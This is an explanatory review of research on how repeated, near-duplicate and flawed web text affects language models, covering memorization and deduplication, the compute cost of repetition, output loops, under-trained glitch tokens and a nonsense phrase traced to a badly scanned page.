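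Memorization may explain only part of the gap between duplicated and unique items, because copied text may be simpler to begin with. Models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4 offer a better comparison. On validation pages with duplicates in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated data had significantly higher perplexity than the model trained on the original. On unique pages, the smaller, 110-million-parameter versions all performed about the same. At least part of the advantage on duplicated pages therefore came from the copies in training.

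The same problem affects question-and-answer benchmarks. Developers often look for questions that share a long run of words with the training data. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 words. Shilov and colleagues argue that this method misses lightly edited copies, which their experiments suggest a model can memorize almost as well as exact ones. They did not measure how much such copies raise benchmark scores.

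### What deduplication leaves behind

The roughly tenfold reduction in the C4 models is the best-known result in favour of deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues found a larger reduction using a different count. In a million samples, the model trained on original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, while the model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. The two results are not independent, however, because Kandpal and colleagues used the same models that Lee and colleagues had trained.

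Carlini and colleagues also tested these models, this time with prompts, and found a smaller benefit from deduplication. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated passages lowered the share recited from 3.6% to 1.2%. There was no benefit above about 100 copies, where it would be most useful. They suspect that deduplication left variants of these sequences in the corpus, and later work on near-copies makes this more plausible.

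Deduplication had a much smaller benefit in the Pythia models, a family of research models trained on The Pile. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the ordinary corpus and one on a deduplicated copy. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the models 32 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The largest ordinary model, with 12 billion parameters, did so for 1.62% of sequences. The deduplicated models recited only slightly less.

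Deduplication did not reduce copying in a test with very short prompts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted several models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and measured the share that fell in copied passages of at least 50 tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters, the share was 0.453% for the ordinary Pythia model and 0.578% for the deduplicated one. At 6.9 billion, it was 0.548% and 0.596%. The deduplicated models also produced slightly more distinct copied passages, so their higher shares did not come just from repeating a few passages.

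A likely reason, suggested by Biderman and colleagues, is that Pythia's developers trained on the smaller, deduplicated corpus for about one and a half passes, which put back some of the repetition they had removed. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly triples recitation, which supports this explanation. But it may be incomplete, because the deduplicated C4 models were trained for two passes and still copied far less than the model trained on the original data. Differences in the corpora, or in how thoroughly their builders removed copies, may also have contributed.

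Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated corpus that partly overlaps with The Pile. Carlini and colleagues found that even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model recited less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. This seems to support deduplication much more strongly, but Meta also left out parts of The Pile, so some of the test text may never have been in OPT's training data.

Some memorization does not depend on duplicates. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on a version without near-duplicate documents, and found no significant difference in counterfactual memorization. The texts with the highest memorization scores, which tend to be tables, foreign-language passages or other unusual writing, were mostly unaffected. This is expected, since deduplication has nothing to remove when a text occurs once. However, the experiment probably exaggerates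 how strongly models memorize such texts, because the team trained for 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual in pretraining.

The deduplicated C4 still contained templated placeholder pages from a school reunion website, identical except for the name of the person and the school. Their counterfactual scores were low, between about 0.02 and 0.04, because the models could learn the template from any of the pages.

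### When recitation is useful

Lee and colleagues counted every long match as memorization, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a quotation. Their count does not show how much of the copying was harmful, and much of what they read seemed fairly innocuous to them. Sometimes a user wants exact text, as when a programmer asks for a standard open-source licence. Carlini and colleagues found such licences among the texts that GPT-Neo models of every size had memorized.

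In another example, Carlini and colleagues gave the models part of a page of quotations, stopping just after the start of a remark about new ideas. The 6-billion-parameter model recited the rest from its training data and credited William James, as the page did. The two smaller models gave less faithful answers. The 2.7-billion-parameter model gave a different ending and credited George Bernard Shaw, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model credited its version to Thomas Paine.

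Most private information probably occurs only once or a few times, so models are unlikely to recite it, though they still can. Lee and colleagues note that deduplication cannot make it safe to train on passwords or medical records, which developers should leave out entirely. A model is more likely to recite an address that appears on dozens of directory pages than one that appears on a single page, and deduplication may miss the repeats if the pages differ slightly.

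Copyrighted text can be especially prone to recitation, because people copy and quote popular works so often. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale found large portions of text stored in four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok). Recitation evidently extends beyond the small research models used in most of these experiments. But without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of it is due to duplicate pages rather than model size or repeated training on the same source.

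The number of copies is a poor guide to which texts a model should be able to recite, since a licence, a song lyric and a cookie notice may all appear thousands of times. Some developers, including the Dolma 3 team, choose what to repeat by selecting documents that score well for quality. But repetition makes those documents easier to recite, and a document with a high quality score may still contain copyrighted text or personal details.

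## What does repeated text cost the rest of a model's learning?

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. The damage depends heavily on how the repeats are distributed. In one recent experiment, a tenth of the training text consisted of a few million tokens that each appeared about 155 times, and the model performed only as well as one trained with two thirds of the compute and no repetition. Yet training on an entire corpus four times does very little harm.

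In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text with a small part repeated. In one case, they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so the copies made up about 10% of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one with 400 million. Repeating a larger part only a few times, or a tiny part many more times, did less damage.

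The repeats especially harmed the models' ability to copy patterns from earlier in the same text. Models do this partly with induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned a Mrs Abernathy, an induction head helps the model predict "Abernathy" the next time "Mrs" appears. A model that has memorized a passage can predict the next word without such a circuit, so heavy repetition may weaken the pressure to develop one.

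Hernandez and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text. For their size, the small models therefore trained for unusually long and the large ones too briefly, which makes it hard to compare the damage from repetition across sizes.

### The most harmful number of repeats

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, giving larger models more text. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, the deduplicated collection of educational pages. The standard training length was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Other runs ranged from a quarter of that length to four times that length.

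In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that occurred once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that each occurred R times, scattered randomly through training. For a given model and training length, the team changed only R, up to a maximum of 20,000.

At the standard training length, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which 690 million were repeated text. Those 690 million could be 69 million tokens seen 10 times each, or 69,000 tokens seen 10,000 times each. The model did worst between these extremes, with about 4.5 million tokens seen around 155 times each. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 tokens seen around 1,400 times each.

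At the worst value of R, loss on text kept out of training was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median increase of 3.1% across the combinations of model size and training length. Performance only partly recovered at very high values of R, so extreme repetition was usually still worse than none.

### How a small rise in loss can equal a third of the compute

A rise of 3% sounds minor. To express it in more practical terms, Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated how much compute a model would have needed to reach the same loss without any repetition. They call the ratio of this amount to the compute actually spent the compute-equivalent gain:

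$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C^*(L)}{C_{\text{actual}}}$$

L is the loss of the model trained with repeats, and C*(L) is the compute that a run without repeats would need to reach it. A value of 1 means that repetition cost nothing, and a value of 0.67 means that it wasted a third of the compute. To find C*(L), the team fitted a curve to six runs without repetition, one for each model size:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5 \, C^{-0.317}$$

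C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The first number is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

With the compute of the largest standard run, the formula gives a loss of about 2.93 without repetition. With 67% of that compute, it gives about 3.01, which is 2.6% higher. Most of the loss is the floor, which no amount of training can remove. The part above the floor rises from 0.56 to 0.64, or by 14%. This part shrinks slowly as compute grows, so getting it back to 0.56 takes about 50% more compute.

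At the worst value of R, the standard runs lost the equivalent of 19% of their compute at the two smallest sizes, 21% at the next two, 26% at 153 million parameters and 33% at 344 million. Larger models are closer to the loss floor, so the same percentage increase in loss is equivalent to losing more of their compute. Their larger compute losses therefore don't mean that repetition raised their loss by more. By the same formula, losing 19% of the compute raises the smallest model's loss by about 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the largest model.

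If the repeated tenth of the text had simply taught the models nothing, it would have wasted around 10% of their compute. The actual waste was two to three times as large, so the repeats must have interfered with what the models learned from the other 90%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a three-parameter curve to only six runs and trained each model once. They have more confidence in the finding that damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats, since this appeared across model sizes and training lengths. They used a single corpus and always repeated 10% of the tokens. In a real corpus, some pages occur twice and others thousands of times, and nobody has measured how the damage adds up across such a mixture.

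### Memorizing at the expense of generalizing

The peak probably occurs because memorizing uses up capacity the model needs for other things. A tiny pool takes up little capacity, however often the model sees it. C4's much-repeated sentence about wedding designs probably does little harm of this kind, because it is so short. A large pool that the model sees a few times is hard to memorize, so the model learns from it much as it would from new text. A pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it uses much of the model's capacity.

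Chudnovsky and colleagues also found such a peak in linear regression, a far simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their version leaves out some of the features that matter. Suppose a program predicts house prices from floor area and location but has no information about condition. Across a thousand different houses, the effects of good and bad condition roughly cancel out. If one run-down house appears in the data 100 times, its low price shifts the weights in the same direction each time, and the program wrongly attributes the low price to floor area or location.

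For n examples that occur once and d examples that occur r times each, the expected error on new examples is

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2 \left[ 1 + \text{tr}\left( G^{-2}\,(C_u + r^2C_d) \right) \right]$$

β_out contains the true weights of the features that the learner cannot see, while C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples. G is their sum with every copy counted, C_u + rC_d. The 1 in the brackets represents the error that remains because the learner cannot see every feature. The second term is the extra error from having limited data. Its r² comes from the fact that all copies of an example share the same hidden features, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

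With a single visible feature, the second term is roughly (n + r²d)/(n + rd)². For a thousand different examples, it is 0.001. Replacing 100 of them with ten examples repeated ten times each raises it to 0.0019, and replacing them with one example repeated 100 times raises it to 0.0109.

In this simplest case, concentrating the repeats on fewer examples always increases the error. A learner with hundreds of features can do better because it can fit five heavily repeated examples almost exactly with about five of its degrees of freedom, leaving the rest for everything else. In the team's simulations, the error was therefore highest for pools of intermediate size. The most harmful pool size grew with the number of visible features, as it did with the number of parameters in the language models.

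The comparison shows that such a peak can arise without anything specific to language models, but it does not prove that the same process causes the peak in language models. Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition damaged induction heads, which is more direct evidence that it changes what a language model learns.

Chudnovsky and colleagues also fitted a formula for the worst number of repeats in a model with N parameters:

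$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \, N^{-0.96}$$

This gives 147 for the 344-million-parameter model, close to the observed 155. It gives about 8 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.9 for one with 70 billion, which is impossible because a document cannot occur less than once. The formula fails because the most harmful pool grows almost with the square of the parameter count, while the repeated text in these experiments grows only in proportion to the parameter count. For a large enough model, the most harmful pool would be bigger than the whole repeated tenth. The formula is also based on models that differ in size by a factor of only ten, so it is weak evidence about which repeats would do the most harm to a commercial model.

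### When a translation acts like a copy

These experiments used exact copies, but large corpora also contain many documents that are worded differently but mean much the same thing. Kazdan and colleagues had found that such documents become unexpectedly common as a corpus grows. They also used gradients to test whether these documents affect training in the same way as copies. A text's gradient is the list of changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on that text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either one changes the model in much the same way.

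The team took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each. Some had random characters swapped, words missing or every other letter capitalised, and others were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. The team compared the gradient of each page with the gradients of its altered versions, using pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

In stronger models, the gradients of a page and its translation were consistently more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, but in weaker models they often were not. The similarity between a page and its translation also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps.

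A weak model is still learning which words and spellings are common in each language, so it mostly learns about French from a French page. A stronger model has already learned much of this and can represent the same content in several languages, so anything new it learns from the page is more likely to be the content, which a translation would also contain.

Kazdan and colleagues express the effect on training as an effective number of documents:

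$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here n is the number of documents in training, K_eff is the effective number of different meanings among them, and ρ measures how closely the gradients of two documents with the same meaning agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A corpus of 100 million documents with 20 million different meanings is equivalent to about 67 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1, but only about 29 million if ρ is 0.5. The same corpus therefore has less effective variety for a model that is better at recognising meaning.

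A translation can still teach a model about the other language. The gradients show only that translations become more alike than unrelated pages. The team did not train on translations to test whether they do as much harm as exact copies.

They lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise such semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a pessimistic substitute. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million. The smaller models did about as well as expected even with small pools. The larger ones fell further and further behind models trained on almost entirely unique text, so a developer who tested a corpus only on small models would have missed the problem.

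Part of the reason is that larger models trained for longer. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on ten times as much text as the smallest and saw each document in a given pool about ten times as often. But a formula based only on training length and pool size greatly underestimated the damage in the largest run with the smallest pool. Kazdan and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models' greater sensitivity to meaning. This seems doubtful, because recognising an exact copy doesn't require understanding it. Larger models may be better at memorising.

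A formula that also allowed the damage to grow with compute predicted the losses with an average error of 0.77%. The error rose only to 0.90% when the team estimated the pool size from how close together the documents' embeddings were. This estimate may help developers, who can measure the embeddings of a real corpus but cannot count its distinct meanings. However, the team has tested the method only on exact repeats.

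### Going through the whole corpus again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied a different kind of repetition, in which all of the training text is repeated equally, as a developer might after running out of new text. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4. One of the largest models went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same design trained on 178 billion different tokens. In smaller models, up to about four passes made no significant difference to average scores on 19 language tasks.

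They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives the following values:

| Passes over the corpus | Equivalent amount of new text, in multiples of the corpus |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 |
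| 8 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |

The formula's total never exceeds 16 times the corpus, however many passes a model makes. The formula also cannot describe harm, because every extra pass adds at least a little to the total. In practice, the loss of some models began to rise partway through training, including models that made 44 passes.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to its scaling law for overfitting, which means learning the details of particular training texts at the expense of performance on new ones. In this law, repeated tokens continue to help, but the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. The penalty is steeper for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text.

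The finding that four passes do almost no harm is compatible with the large losses that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. A document seen four times is much harder to memorize than one seen 155 times, and the harm to their models was also smaller when a large pool had few repeats. The amount of repeated text matters too. The most harmful pool for the 344-million-parameter model had about one token for every 76 parameters, so the model could feasibly memorize much of it. The 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained four times on 44 billion tokens, or about five tokens for every parameter, which is far too many to store word for word.

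The harm from repeating text also depends on what the developer could have done instead. Muennighoff and colleagues found that with only 100 million unique tokens, about what remains for Basque or Slovenian after filtering one web corpus, the model with the lowest loss used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the usual rule suggests. New text is much better than dozens of passes over the same text, but when there is no more of it, those passes can be much better than stopping after one.

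The same team tested whether removing duplicates is worthwhile if the developer then has to repeat the remaining text. They removed documents from C4 that shared a string of 100 characters with another document, which left 21 billion tokens, and trained a model on four passes through these tokens. Deduplication did not improve the model's scores on the 19 tasks. But the tasks did not measure how much the model recites its training data, and reducing recitation is one of the main reasons to deduplicate.

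### Repeating good text on purpose

Developers often have plenty of ordinary web text but only limited text in a subject they care about. They can repeat the scarce text, but then they have to leave out some of the web pages. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested this with computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. They took unique text equal to 2.5% to 10% of the training length, repeated it up to seven times, and filled the rest of the training data with web pages that each appeared once.

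Loss on new text from the same subject was lowest after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Subjects that the model could predict well generally benefited from more repeats. The best number of passes hardly changed with the amount of unique text.

Each additional pass over mathematics also replaced some web text, so the model got more practice in the subject even as it risked overfitting. The numbers above therefore do not show that a fifth pass is as good as new mathematics. In a second comparison, Li and colleagues kept the subject's share of the training fixed and varied only how much of it was new, and new text was always better. Four passes over a smaller set of mathematics raised the loss only slightly, but for Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two. This may be because each Wikipedia article contains facts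 that the others lack, whereas many mathematical problems use the same methods.

With the share of mathematics fixed in this way, up to four passes over it had little effect on the loss for news and scientific papers. This result is also compatible with the damage in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiment, because the pools here were large and the repeats few. It may not hold for text repeated a hundred times.

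Findings seem to conflict on whether larger models tolerate more repetition. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more, as long as the training text grows in proportion to the model. When models of all sizes were trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones did best with fewer repeats.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second case in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web pages from FineWeb and trained models of five sizes on about 3.7 billion tokens each. A model with 30 million parameters reached its lowest loss on new Wikipedia text after about 24 passes over the articles, while models with 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters reached theirs after about five.

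Such differences can mislead developers who choose a mixture with a small test. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture in the full run was 85% web pages and 15% Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues first looked for it with a test one sixteenth as long, using the whole set of articles. Even a model trained only on Wikipedia went through the articles just twice or so, too few times to show the damage from repetition, so Wikipedia with no web pages looked best in the test. When the team also cut the set of articles to a sixteenth, so that each mixture repeated them as often as in the full run, the estimate was within 10 percentage points of the full run's best share.

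## Can flawed pages make a model loop or emit nonsense?

Language models sometimes repeat one sentence until they hit their length limit, fail to repeat a word that a user has just typed, or present a meaningless phrase as an established technical term. Flawed web text can contribute to all three failures in different ways. Experiments show that repetition in training text can make loops more common, and that models handle a word badly if it has its own token but rarely appeared in training. The best-known nonsense phrase probably came from a badly scanned page, though outsiders cannot check every step.

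Some nonsense output isn't caused by training data. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave users strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to software that calculated wrong numbers on certain GPU configurations.

### How a loop forms

To generate text, software picks the next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, so the output is close to that of greedy decoding.

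One GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles wrote that "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict", then wrote it again. Once such a sentence is in the text, the model's induction heads can find it and make the model more likely to copy it. Each copied word lengthens the match with the earlier sentence and makes the next word easier to copy. Each repetition of the sentence also gives the model another example of what comes next.

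Random sampling can break a loop, but is less likely to when the model is more confident. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces the whole sentence 12% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 82%, and at 0.999 it is 98%.

A model may learn this growing confidence because it helps predict web pages. Suppose that one page in 1,000 repeats a line endlessly, and that on all other pages each line has a 10% chance of being repeated immediately. At the start of a page, the chance that the first line will repeat is about 10%. After two repeats the chance of another is 18%, after three it is 55%, and after five it is 99%, because by then the page is almost certainly an endless one. This becomes a problem when the model predicts from its own output in the same way.

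Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained models with about 85 million parameters on walks through a maze in which a start point leads to a junction with five corridors, only one of which leads to the goal. In the basic version, the training walks took the right corridor from the junction 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the right corridor splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly.

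The team then replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. With these examples, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas without them it stayed roughly constant. The models differed only in their data, so the looped examples caused the rise. Pipis and colleagues suggest that web pages with heavily repeated text have the same effect on large models, which is plausible but untested.

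### Four explanations for looping

Researchers disagree about what mainly causes loops. Some blame the training objective, which doesn't train a model to continue its own text. Others blame decoding, because software that always picks the most likely word produces dull, repetitive text, while people often choose fairly unlikely words. A third group blames the circuits in the model that copy earlier text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the most basic cause is repetition in the training data.

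These explanations are largely compatible. Repetition in the data could teach a model to copy, its circuits could do the copying, and greedy decoding could keep it from stopping. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that loops have no single cause.

Li and colleagues measured repetition within a passage, which is different from the same document occurring many times in a corpus. Their score is

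$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The phrase "the cat and the cat" contains four two-word sequences, of which three are different, so its rep-2 score is 25%.

The team sorted passages by rep-2 within each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers. They divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, from least to most repetitive, and trained a small GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training data. But sorting by repetition probably also sorts by subject and style, since a list of football results repeats more words than a biography, so the correlation does not show that repetition alone made the difference.

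### Hiding the repeats during training

To isolate the effect of repetition, Li and colleagues trained models on complete datasets but hid some of the repeated words from the models' attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier words. If a two-word sequence occurred more than once in a passage, there was a 60% chance that all its occurrences were hidden. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives rep-4 scores for text generated with greedy decoding.

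| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

Hiding random words had a much smaller effect, so learning from repeated words does contribute to loops. But the experiment left the repeated words in the data and changed only which words the model could use to predict the next one. The result fits the copying-circuit explanation as well as the data explanation, because a model is less likely to learn to copy earlier occurrences if they are often hidden from it.

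Hiding repeats also made the models worse at prediction. On Wikitext-103, it raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random words raised it to 23.5. Much of the repetition in good writing is useful. An article about a lobster species, for example, repeats the species' name, and when Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of such words from an ordinary model, it predicted the later ones noticeably less well.

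The team also argue that earlier remedies for looping work because they penalise repeated words. One of these, ScaleGrad, discourages a model in training from reusing any word already in the passage, and reduced rep-4 on Wikitext-103 from 32.6% to 4.4%. Applying it only to words that the training text repeats gave 6.9%, while applying it to an equally large random selection of earlier words gave 10.9%. Targeting repeated words worked better, but the random selection still achieved most of the reduction, which weakens the claim that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause.

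Larger models loop less, up to a point. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but little after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Hiding repeats during fine-tuning also reduced repetition in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, giving a rep-4 score of 3.7%, compared with 45.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, can also reduce looping. Output from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rep-2 score of 47.8% before tuning and 15.1% after tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. Tuning the model instead on Wikipedia passages rewritten as instructions, which had nearly twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised the score from 47.8% to 54.1%. The two sets also differ in subject and kind of answer, so their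 repetition rates may explain only part of the gap.

None of these experiments removed broken or templated pages from a web corpus and then counted how often the model looped. A page that lists the same keyword 200 times is an extreme case of the repetition that Li and colleagues studied, and the maze experiment suggests that even rare cases like this could matter. Many pipelines already delete such pages, but how much this reduces looping is unknown.

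### Loops in recent models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models problems from the AIME, a high-school math competition, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems.

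Repetition in the data does not easily explain some of these results. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained to reason on text written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the larger model looped in 4% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. The smaller model is very unlikely to have learned this from examples that seldom looped, although repetition in its earlier training may have contributed. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to imperfect learning. In their account, the smaller model often cannot find the next step of an argument, so restating the last step becomes the most likely continuation.

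Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger one. In a version of the maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong corridors, random choices helped a model leave loops but did not teach it the route. Its walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.6.

Post-training can reduce loops directly. Cardoso and colleagues took models that transcribe scanned documents and trained them to prefer correct transcriptions over their own looped ones. This reduced the rate of loops by up to 87.6%, and the two final models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of the test documents.

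Commercial models still loop, although the evidence is mostly user complaints. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a programmer describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing the word "are" about a thousand times while reasoning. A developer in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* traced loops to software that forced the output into a fixed format, which could block the tokens the model needed to finish. Such reports do not show how common loops are, and the second gives a cause unrelated to training data.

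### Words the model never learned

The second failure begins before pretraining, when developers build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that occurs often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer gets its own token, whether it is a common word or a line of spam.

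Suppose a gambling site's slogan appears 50,000 times in the sample used to build the tokenizer, so the slogan becomes a single token. The developers then remove the site from the training corpus. Each token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to reflect how the token is used. Because the model never encounters the slogan's token during training, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values or shrinks towards zero. The model also learns to give the token almost no probability, since it is never the correct next one. If a user later types the slogan, the model receives an almost meaningless embedding and cannot easily repeat the slogan.

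In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such under-trained tokens in dozens of open models. They ranked tokens by how much their embeddings resembled those of unused tokens, took the top 2%, and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

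The clearest pattern appears among models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different data. The team tested just under 1,000 candidates for each model in the table.

| Model | Tokenizer | Match between tokenizer data and training data | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | closer | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | less close | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | same corpus | 10 |
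| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | same corpus | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | different corpus | 178 |

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it. The counts closely matched what they had inferred from the embeddings. Filtering is only one possible reason for a low count. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as GPT-2's "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs outside the longer username "TheNitromeFan".

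A single odd document can sometimes create a token. StarCoder2's developers published their tokenizer's training data, which let Land and Bartolo trace several long tokens to one file that demonstrates very long variable names in Java by repeating filler Latin. Several Swiss German tokens came from one file of solutions to a word game.

Other searches use broader definitions. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 tokens that caused odd behaviour in ten models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, classed between 12% and 20% of the vocabularies of ten models as faulty. However, they included any token that a model could not spell or whose characters it could not count, and models can fail those tests on familiar words.

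Tang and colleagues also provide good evidence that the token itself causes many of these failures. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, described a game about building forts. Without changing the model, the team replaced such tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, which fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. Some of the gain may come from words being easier to spell in smaller pieces.

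### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the researcher Tianle Cai published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. Many were phrases from gambling and pornography sites, and the longest advertised free Japanese pornography, according to an MIT Technology Review article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters and labelled 773 as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about pornography. The paper gives inconsistent totals for these long tokens, so the polluted share could be from about a fifth to almost half.

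GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of ordinary Chinese ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the same phrases, which its older tokenizer splits into smaller pieces. The phrases are therefore not too obscure to copy, and GPT-4o's vocabulary is the most likely cause of its failures, though the two models also differ in other ways. The problem extends beyond GPT-4o because OpenAI used the same vocabulary for later models. *gpt-oss* describes the tokenizer of OpenAI's open models as an extension of GPT-4o's.

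These tokens are strong evidence that spam was common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Whether the spam also reached the training corpus is less clear. If OpenAI had filtered it out before training, that would explain the failures. But GPT-4o sometimes answered one spam phrase with others, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was trained on them together in pretraining and then hardly at all in later stages. To show how such phrases could end up together in pretraining data, they give the example of an ordinary news page in mC4, a multilingual web corpus, with gambling phrases at its top and bottom. One of GPT-4o's spam tokens occurred there 67 times.

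Zhang and colleagues also estimate that pages related to one pornographic actor made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They inferred this from the position of the actor's name in the vocabulary, which reflects how common the name was in the tokenizer's data. If OpenAI filtered the training corpus more strictly than the tokenizer's data, the estimate is too high.

### A nonsense phrase from a scanned page

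Some errors use ordinary words but are wrong in content. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, yet the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 and that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in that article, so a program that reads straight across the page joins them.

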